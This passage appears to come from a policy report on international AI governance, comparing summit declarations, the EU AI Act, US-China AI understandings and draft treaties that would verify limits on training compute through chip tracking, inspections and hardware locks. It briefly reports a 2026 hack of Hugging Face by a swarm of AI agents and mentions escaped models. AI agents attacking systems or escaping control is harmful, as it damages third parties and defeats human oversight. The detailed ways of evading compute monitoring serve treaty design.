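| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU, including China | United States, United Kingdom | Almost nothing |
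| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States, China and the EU | No major AI power | Almost nothing |

At Bletchley Park, the signatories agreed that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that its developers had a strong responsibility to test it. In Seoul, ministers also agreed to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, but China did not join them. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised heavy regulation, and his government refused to sign a text that covered inclusion and sustainability more than danger. Britain objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and paid too little attention to national security. The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, whose promises were voluntary.

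The closest thing to a verifiable commitment came from companies. In Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish, by the Paris summit, how they would handle severe risks, including the point at which they would not develop or release a model. Anyone could see whether a company had published a policy, and several missed the deadline. But the declarations gave governments no right to check whether a company followed its policy.

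EU voting rules do not explain these texts. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration without needing anyone else's approval. Later the same month, they opposed binding rules for the most capable models in the EU's AI law.

### Could the EU bind itself?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal dealt mainly with risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. By November the Act was close to agreement. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a paper arguing that these developers should follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg hoped to compete with American companies, and the French and German governments listened to them. A meeting on 10 November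 broke down over the issue.

The three governments represented nearly half of the EU's population, so they needed only one more state to block the law. But the Act also needed the Parliament's approval, and the Parliament's negotiators, like the legislature in the inspection example, had a minimum demand, which was binding rules for these models. On 8 December, after three days of talks, the two sides agreed on a compromise.

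All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the duties. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can comply by following a code of practice that companies helped to write, so the three governments got part of what they wanted. All 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

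The AI Act is stronger than any AI commitment the EU has secured from other governments. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act is EU law, not an international commitment, so foreign governments have no right to see the evidence the Commission collects, and the EU can change the rules without consulting them.

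The EU has already delayed parts of its AI Act. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the day after the French president and the German chancellor called for one. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Technical standards were running late, which gave even supporters of the Act a reason to wait. Companies and the Trump administration had also pressed for looser rules.

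These changes also affected the Framework Convention, the EU's only AI treaty, because the EU's declaration relies on the Act to keep the promise about companies. The EU agreed on the delay in the same spring that it ratified the treaty. Its many veto holders did not prevent the delay, because the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments both preferred to wait.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to enforce the Act in full.

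| Commitment | Depth | Bindingness | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Shallow for the EU, whose law already covered companies. Other parties choose their own measures for companies | Treaty, but not yet in force | National reports, no inspections | Only the EU has ratified |
| Autonomous weapons talks | None so far | Undecided until after 2028 | None | Two-year mandate, with a veto for every party |
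| Summit declarations | Shallow | None | None for governments | The United States stayed out in Paris and returned in New Delhi |
| AI Act's rules for the most capable models | Moderate: tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Binding on companies, not owed to other governments | The Commission can test models and fine developers | On schedule, although the EU delayed other parts of the Act |

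### Division or a weak hand?

The EU achieved most in international negotiations where its internal rules were most flexible. The Commission negotiated the Framework Convention under a mandate that governments could approve by majority, and the negotiations produced a treaty. On autonomous weapons, where one member could block a joint position, the bloc never called for a treaty. Meunier's model would predict this pattern.

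The opponents differed too, however. The Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022, before governments began drafting the convention, and China was not involved. In Geneva, both countries had a veto. If Russia had still belonged to the Council of Europe, the Commission's majority mandate might not have produced even a weak treaty. The subjects also differed, and governments give up control over product rules far more readily than control over weapons.

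The EU's weak position in frontier AI is a simpler explanation of why it gained so little from others. Stanford University counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. A government that asks others to hold back usually has to offer some restraint itself. Germany could offer the Americans a stimulus at Bonn, and at Kyoto the EU had large emissions to cut. A European promise to stop training the largest models would be worth little to Washington or Beijing, and a united Europe with the same companies could not have offered more.

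But Europe does have a market that American developers want. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to follow the rules wherever it trained the model. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code of practice in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety. The EU thus used its own law, without negotiating with any foreign government, to obtain from American companies much of what it could not get from the American government. This fits Meunier's exception for a demanding bloc that can retaliate, although the EU did not use market access as leverage in the treaty talks, the weapons talks or the summits.

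Britain, which has fewer veto holders than the EU, offers a rough comparison. Its AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023, soon obtained voluntary access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic and tested some before their release in 2024. The EU got its enforcement powers two years later, but they have a legal basis, whereas companies can withdraw voluntary access. Britain did not persuade other governments to accept inspections either. It hosted the first AI safety summit, where the United States and China both signed a declaration that required almost nothing of them.

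The EU may soon have another chance, since Uuk reports that Brussels is considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections. If the Commission proposes an agreement on testing commercial models, a qualified majority could probably approve it, but a single member government could block a proposal that extended to military systems or intelligence agencies.

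## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and does either act as one?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so the two governments could offer each other a great deal of restraint, while the EU has little to offer either. Since November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents have reached four understandings on AI. Two are statements of principle about keeping humans in charge of weapons. The other two set up regular talks and a line for warning each other about incidents. None is a treaty, and no US president has sent any of them to the Senate.

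### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva the following May. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the official talks as modest.

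In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required no change in American practice, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved in every step critical to such a decision. China had published no comparable rule about AI, but it had shown no public sign of planning to let a machine decide.

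The talks then lapsed for more than a year. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one person who dealt with the incoming Trump team said that he had urged it to continue the talks but that it did not seem particularly interested. The White House changed its mind in spring 2026, after the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that alarmed officials in both capitals. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing that May. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue between governments before the White House formally announced it.

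In late July, the United States and China still had no firm dates for AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Their teams discussed AI in September during a round of trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After meeting the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

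Within a week, Trump and Xi had agreed to the idea at a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical. In each, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next session would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". The White House called the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

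Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese state news agency's account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention any agreement on military decisions (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither side has explained how the military promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

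It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the talks were still due that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese account of the summit does not mention a session of the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that was not a meeting of officials who can go through testing methods.

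### What each side could check

None of the four understandings includes verification, and the promises about weapons would be hard to verify. To confirm that a person controls every nuclear launch, the United States and China would have to inspect each other's command systems, which neither military is likely to allow. Even with inspections, an officer who approves a computer's recommendation within ten seconds would arguably satisfy the wording.

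The promise from Shenzhen could be the deepest of the four. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for weapons that choose their own targets. A rule that humans take part in every military decision involving AI would go further. But Bessent also described a narrower rule that covers only "major" operations, which a commander could accept without changing much.

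The incident channel is more practical. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Lim and Kok. If such agents had attacked a Chinese company, Beijing could have mistaken the attack for an American military operation, and a quick call might have prevented retaliation. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, and the threshold for calling is unclear. Each side also decides for itself whether to report an incident, so the other would learn of an unreported one only by other means.

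The United States and the Soviet Union had a firmer arrangement for nuclear accidents. Their 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that risked a nuclear detonation. It was legally binding without going to the Senate as a treaty, so Trump could have offered Xi something similar.

Earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China suspended several military channels in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and its defence minister declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and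 its leaders did not have to win a vote to take any of these steps.

| Understanding | Depth | Bindingness | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Very shallow: already American policy | None | None | No sign that either side has dropped it |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Shallow: a promise to meet | None | None | Earlier talks lapsed when the presidency changed |
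| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Modest, if the two sides use it | None | None: each side reports on itself | Untested |
| Humans in military AI decisions, November 2026 | Between shallow and deep, depending on what counts as "major" | None | None | Untested, and the two governments describe it differently |

### Who decides for the United States?

An American promise about AI depends on agencies that have not settled which of them is in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine bodies or pairs of bodies involved, among them the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal centre that tests AI models. None clearly controls model testing, release decisions, or talks with other countries about risk. A June 2026 executive order began a classified process for testing models' cyberattack capabilities, but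 the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. Asia Society thinks these conditions will make it hard to turn even a dialogue with political backing into a lasting process.

The Treasury leads the talks with China, while the Commerce Department controls exports of AI chips. Bessent had described differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down those differences and said that everyone followed the president's instructions. If that is true, the president's views matter most. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

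The administration has relied on voluntary promises at home too. Trump signed an accord with AI companies on 29 September, four days after the Washington summit. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These auditors could eventually produce evidence that an American negotiator might show to Beijing, but a company's evidence would no longer be available if it withdrew from the accord.

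Company heads and presidential advisers disagree about how fast AI should advance. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that mostly protect the companies that asked for them. Amodei also does not want to give China an advantage. According to Lim and Kok, he wrote in September that a Chinese lead would seriously endanger the United States and everyone else. This is a heterogeneous conflict in Putnam's sense, because some Americans would reject an agreement with China for limiting American companies at all, and others for not limiting Chinese companies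 enough.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models. If one passed, a president could promise Beijing that American companies would test their models, and could force them to do so. The promise would be more believable but shallower by Downs's measure, since American law would already require the tests.

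Some states acted before the federal government. A California law of 2025 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office, and New York passed a similar law that year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. States cannot veto foreign policy, since a treaty with domestic legal force overrides state law, but they do affect what the federal government knows. The federal government can warn Beijing about an American model only if the company has told somebody in Washington, and in some cases the company's only legal duty to report may be to California.

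### Who decides for China?

Scholars of Chinese politics have long doubted that Beijing acts as one. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) studied energy projects and found that power was split among ministries and provinces of similar rank. None could give the others orders, so large projects needed long bargaining. Lieberthal later called the system "fragmented authoritarianism". Andrew Mertha's work on dam projects in the 2000s found that journalists, campaigners and local officials could sometimes influence decisions too. Much of this research predates Xi, who has since drawn more power to the Party's central bodies, and it concerns domestic policy, where officials have more room to argue than in dealings with Washington.

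Asia Society names many bodies with a role in Chinese AI policy, including the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science and foreign affairs, the planning commission, the security ministries and the army. Their aims differ. The internet regulator is accountable for chatbot output that reaches the public, while the planning commission and the industry ministry want growth and a domestic chip industry.

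China's internet regulator, acting alone, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 that required companies to guarantee that their training data were truthful and accurate. Seven agencies, including the planning commission and the science ministry, issued the final version in July. It required companies to take effective measures to improve the quality of their data, and it exempted systems that they did not offer to the public. Bargaining among ministries could explain the changes, but so could lobbying, since companies had complained about the draft.

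China's local governments have their own interests. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted regulations to promote AI in 2022, and many cities have subsidised computing power. In July 2025 Xi publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. An agreement to cap or count data centres would rely on local officials who had competed to build them and whose records may be unreliable.

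Chinese companies sometimes act separately from the state too. Zhipu AI signed the company commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the Chinese government signed neither of the summit's declarations. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the accusation "groundless". If the copying took place, Beijing may have tolerated it or not known about it, and either possibility would worry an American negotiator who wanted a promise about Chinese laboratories.

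Outsiders can see little of how China makes these decisions. They can compare a draft regulation with the final one, but they cannot observe the Party leadership's debates, the army's view of a rule on autonomous weapons, or whether anyone objected to the incident channel before Xi agreed to it. China's account of Shenzhen omits the military understanding that Bessent described. The omission could reflect resistance from the army, but it could equally mean that Bessent described a vague exchange too generously, or that Chinese officials prefer not to publish such details. Public evidence does not show which explanation is right, so "unitary" describes China's written procedure more than how it actually decides.

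### Few people to ask, or little to agree on?

The two leaders may have been able to reach the four understandings because hardly anyone else had to consent. The incident channel fits this explanation well, since it went from a public American proposal to an agreement between presidents in less than a week. By contrast, the EU took 20 months to ratify the Framework Convention after signing it, even though only its own institutions had to approve.

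Even when leaders agree quickly, they may need a long time to get their ministries to act. Officials took six months to arrange the Geneva talks after Biden and Xi agreed to them. After the 2026 Beijing summit, about four months passed before officials formally discussed AI.

The other explanation is that they agreed easily because they promised so little, and the evidence favours it. Both governments with many veto holders and governments with few signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. When a promise requires nothing of a government, the number of people who could refuse it hardly matters. Similarly, Vladimir Putin said the declaration on nuclear risks that he, Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

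Domestic approval does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the two presidents have not gone further even where they did not need it. Trump could have promised Xi a minimum standard of testing through an executive agreement, or through a commitment without legal force, as Obama did with Iran, but he did not want to. In the inspection example, suppose A's president will accept no more than 2 inspections a year at home, although her legislature would ratify 6. Removing the legislature's limit would then change nothing. American and Chinese leaders seem to be in this position on AI so far. Xi has called for safety coordination more warmly than Trump has, but Beijing has also objected to measures that could stop it from catching up.

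Having few people to consult probably made it easier for the presidents to reach the understandings personally and inside a trade negotiation. As a result, the talks depend on good relations between the two men and on a trade truce that they extended by only two months in September. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the stability more durable (Fortune). A dialogue that officials held on a fixed schedule would be harder to drop quietly than one that depends on the next summit.

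### Could either government accept a binding treaty?

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should not sign one. They say that Americans disagree about what a safe or fair model would be, and that a treaty limiting what AI systems could tell people might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. They also think verification would fail, because inspectors would need access to models and data that governments and companies will not share, and because the cost of training advanced systems is changing rapidly. They think illiberal states would cheat and use the time to catch up.

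The claim about cheating is too strong, because the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had promised to give up under the INF Treaty, although Russia later built one that the treaty banned. Their doubts about access are harder to answer, because the United States dropped its own demand for short-notice inspections anywhere in 1987 to keep Soviet inspectors out of secret plants. McBride and Thierer also thought that fears of AI were exaggerated, a view that became harder to hold in Washington after Mythos and the Hugging Face hack.

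Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks that treaties written before a crisis are nearly impossible because the great powers have little reason to want them. The United States can regulate its own companies without anyone's help, and verification would require both countries to reveal secrets. Governments also keep changing their minds about what AI is. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical product regulation and nearly collapsed when heads of government started to see AI as a matter of economic strategy. A treaty that takes years to negotiate would go through several such changes. He instead expects leaders to make narrow agreements in a hurry after something has gone wrong.

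Events in 2026 partly bear this out. It took an alarming model, Mythos, to bring the Trump administration back to talks, and the result was narrow and bilateral. The alarm led to no limits, which suggests that a shock on that scale is not enough to produce them. Around the time of the first official talks, China-US Focus judged a formal treaty unlikely soon and warned that parallel statements would be hard to verify and enforce.

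Others think the politics could change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty to ban superhuman AI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that leaders avoided nuclear war because they understood that they would suffer from it too, and that leaders could come to see AI the same way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama and Biden, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The signatures show that the issue has not yet divided Americans neatly by party, but not that 67 senators would vote to approve a treaty.

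Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the two countries do not need to trust each other before setting up an incident system. They only need to accept that they share vulnerabilities. The same may be true of some binding rules, such as a duty to report an escaped model.

The Senate's record gives some reason to think a treaty is possible. Senators rejected the Versailles Treaty for the last time in 1920, but two years later they approved the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited American battleships, by 74 votes to 1. Leicht uses the naval treaty as a model of an agreement that became possible only once the costs of an arms race were plain. In the model by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, senators give a hawkish president the benefit of the doubt, and Trump might get it too because he is not seen as a supporter of AI regulation. But he was conspicuously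 warm towards Xi in Washington, and senators who think he wants a deal for its own sake might demand something in return for ratification, perhaps tighter chip controls, that Beijing would not accept.

In China, a treaty would need the Standing Committee's approval, which it would almost certainly get if Xi wanted it. Beijing would worry more about whether the United States would keep its promise. China helped negotiate the nuclear agreement with Iran, and an American president abandoned it less than three years later.

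## What would a verifiable AI agreement ask of a state or a bloc?

Most proposals for a binding AI treaty would limit the computing power used to train a model, because inspectors can count chips but nobody can reliably predict before training how dangerous a model will be. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Proposals usually measure a data centre's computing power in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

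The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes 15 articles to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would therefore ban models that the EU's AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25, only regulates.

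### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but that Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster.

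Satellites can help because chips give off heat, and large data centres need unusual cooling equipment. The table lists what an outsider could see at each site and how quickly Scher and colleagues estimate the site could break the 10^24 limit if its chips ran at half their top speed.

| Size of the site, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the limit | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very large power and cooling plants |
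| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers out of proportion to the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing unusual |

A site with 1,000 chips looks ordinary from above but could still break the limit in under two weeks. One program that searches satellite pictures found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

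Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for the buildings that house them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, so inspectors could register each new chip at the factory. Smuggling could get around this, and Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably already reached China illegally.

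A chip could also report its own position by answering a coded question from a server in a known place, which times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem further away, but not nearer. To fake a nearer position, a cheat would have to steal the secret key that identifies the chip and let another device answer for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the software version of this method as nearly ready and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to run for several years. Exporters could try it first, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, because the United States already wants to know whether chips it sells abroad stay where the buyer said they would.

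### Declarations and inspections

Under the superintelligence draft, each state has 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). The register records the chips' location, type and serial numbers. States update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If sales records show that a company bought 5,000 chips and the register lists 3,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 2,000. Someone could still cheat by buying through intermediaries or leaving a whole site off the register.

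A register requires no new technology, but it takes time. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest clusters on the first day, clusters of 1,000 chips by the tenth day, and clusters of 100 chips by the hundredth. They expect the smallest to take until the second year, so even an honest government would probably miss the 120-day deadline.

At declared sites, inspectors would stay continuously to count chips, install cameras and check that nobody removes anything. They could also demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, up to 20 times a year in each state, and the state would have to let them in within 24 hours. During the wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove a thousand chips, but the owner could still delete a model within minutes. Ansari classes physical inspection as usable now. Its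 main drawback is the number of inspectors it requires.

### Checking what the chips compute

A registered data centre can still run a forbidden job, so inspectors would need records of what it runs. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that resembles a financial audit. The operator declares every job, inspectors confirm the declarations, and the two sides check whether enough unexplained computing time remains for a banned run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run at the 10^24 limit needs only about 280,000 of them, or 4 per cent. If the records accounted for only 95 per cent of the month's chip-hours, enough would remain for a violation.

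Inspectors could test the declarations by rerunning a sample of the jobs and comparing the results. But the jobs may contain trade or military secrets, so both governments would need a computer that they trusted not to leak them, and no such computer exists. As a partial answer, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recording shows a violation.

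Software can also guess from a cluster's power use and network traffic whether it is training a model. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy in tests where operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who disguise their work. Violators would have a strong incentive to disguise theirs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a violator with a small secret site would also want to use the big monitored clusters, because they hold most of the computing power.

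Future chips could do some of the checking. In one design, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case, counts its operations and reports them. It could also stop the chip unless somebody renews its licence, or slow it to 1 per cent of its normal speed. An attacker might break the seal, find a flaw in the software or use older chips that lack the device. Ansari cites estimates that developers would need between 18 months and four years to build the mechanism, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about adding it to existing chips.

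Rival governments would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on such chips, suggest that each side could supply its own security processor, and that the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Independent testers would examine a random sample from the production line. If 1,000 altered chips got through the factory and testers sampled one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip.

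### Whose consent does each step need?

A head of state can agree to all this at a summit, but other people own the chips, run the buildings and keep the records. The table lists the main ones. On paper, China is the closest real example of the "centralised state". The entries for the United States and the EU assume that the agreement covers private companies as well as government sites.

| Step | Centralised state | United States | European Union |
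|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | The leadership, which can order sellers to hand over records | The Commerce Department for exports. Probably Congress for a lasting duty on sales at home | National authorities, which license exports. Member governments and the European Parliament for a common register |
| Declaring data centres | The leadership, though local officials supply the figures | The president for a temporary order, Congress for a lasting law, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies for their own sites | A qualified majority and the Parliament for commercial sites, each member state for defence and intelligence sites |
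| Inspecting them | The leadership and, in practice, the army for its own sites | Congress, and a judge if an owner refuses entry | The Commission and national authorities for commercial sites, each member state for secret ones |
| Examining records | The leadership, which can change its own secrecy laws | Congress, and companies that may sue to protect trade secrets | The Commission, which can already demand documents from AI developers, and member states for secret work |
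| Chips that enforce limits | The leadership and the army | Congress, Nvidia and other chip designers, the Pentagon | Member states for military chips. For the rest, the EU would depend on designs that mostly come from abroad |

Some of these duties are easy for an American president to impose and for a successor to remove. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs and large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A law would last longer but would give companies a reason to go to court. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer refuses to let them in. Judges grant such warrants fairly easily, and the government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors are American, and a warrant that let Chinese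 officials into an OpenAI data centre would be new.

The EU has firm authority over commercial data centres. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 already requires most of those above 500 kilowatts, enough to power roughly 500 H100-equivalents, to report their energy use. But the directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state. If a cloud company rented half a building to a bank and half to an intelligence service, the EU would therefore oversee the bank's half and the national government would oversee the rest.

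Scher and colleagues foresee such difficulties and would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. This would make consent easier to get everywhere, including from the Chinese army. It would also weaken checks where a government could most easily hide a banned run.

### A council of two

The draft would create an Executive Council to run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first two members. Both must consent to every active decision, and either can veto a decision of the technical body that does the daily work. The council may invite other countries to its discussions, but they have no vote. It can admit new members, and Scher and colleagues mention states with great power or particular leverage over AI. By that standard, the Netherlands, home of ASML, might have a better claim to a seat than the EU.

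The parties to the draft are "States", and none of the articles provides for a bloc. Negotiators could add a clause letting the EU join, as the Kyoto Protocol's negotiators did, but they would have to decide whether to count it as one party. The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year applies to each party, so inspectors could make up to 20 visits across all 27 member countries if the EU counted as one, or up to 540 if its members joined separately.

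European governments would give up a great deal under this arrangement. If a French company wanted to train a modest model with 10^23 operations, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, but no European would have to be asked. The council's two members could also jointly amend the agreement for everybody. As a last resort, other parties could bomb a country's AI hardware to stop it from building superintelligence, and the country's allies would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the agreement's conditions.

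The power to amend matters in Washington too. After the Senate approved the text, the president's representative could accept new limits or relax old ones without another Senate vote. Two-thirds of the Senate would be unlikely to agree to that without conditions.

Giving the EU a seat would create a different problem, because in a three-member body that decides by consensus, it could block any challenge inspection in the world. If EU governments had to agree unanimously on how to vote, any one of them could block an inspection alone.

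*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, proposes a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect ten more members by region for two-year terms. A majority could approve a challenge inspection, so eight votes would be enough even if the country concerned objected. France would always have a seat and other European countries might win some, but the EU itself would have none. The EU's members would have 27 votes in the conference of all parties.

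*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes that a network of national AI safety institutes audit developers and order a pause if the risks are too high. It lists both the EU and France as already having an institute. If the two disagreed about a model from Mistral in Paris, someone would have to decide whose order applied.

Most of these proposals treat each party as one actor because they address a different question. Scher and Thiergart ask how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other, and they assume that both want an agreement badly enough to overcome resistance at home. Koopmanschap and Barten study only whether checks would work technically, and warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement sooner than technical limits do. These are sensible ways to divide the work, and many domestic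 objections would probably weaken if leaders came to believe that superintelligence might kill everyone. But the approach makes deliberate cheating look like the main danger, and the proposals hardly cover governments that want to comply but cannot provide all the access required.

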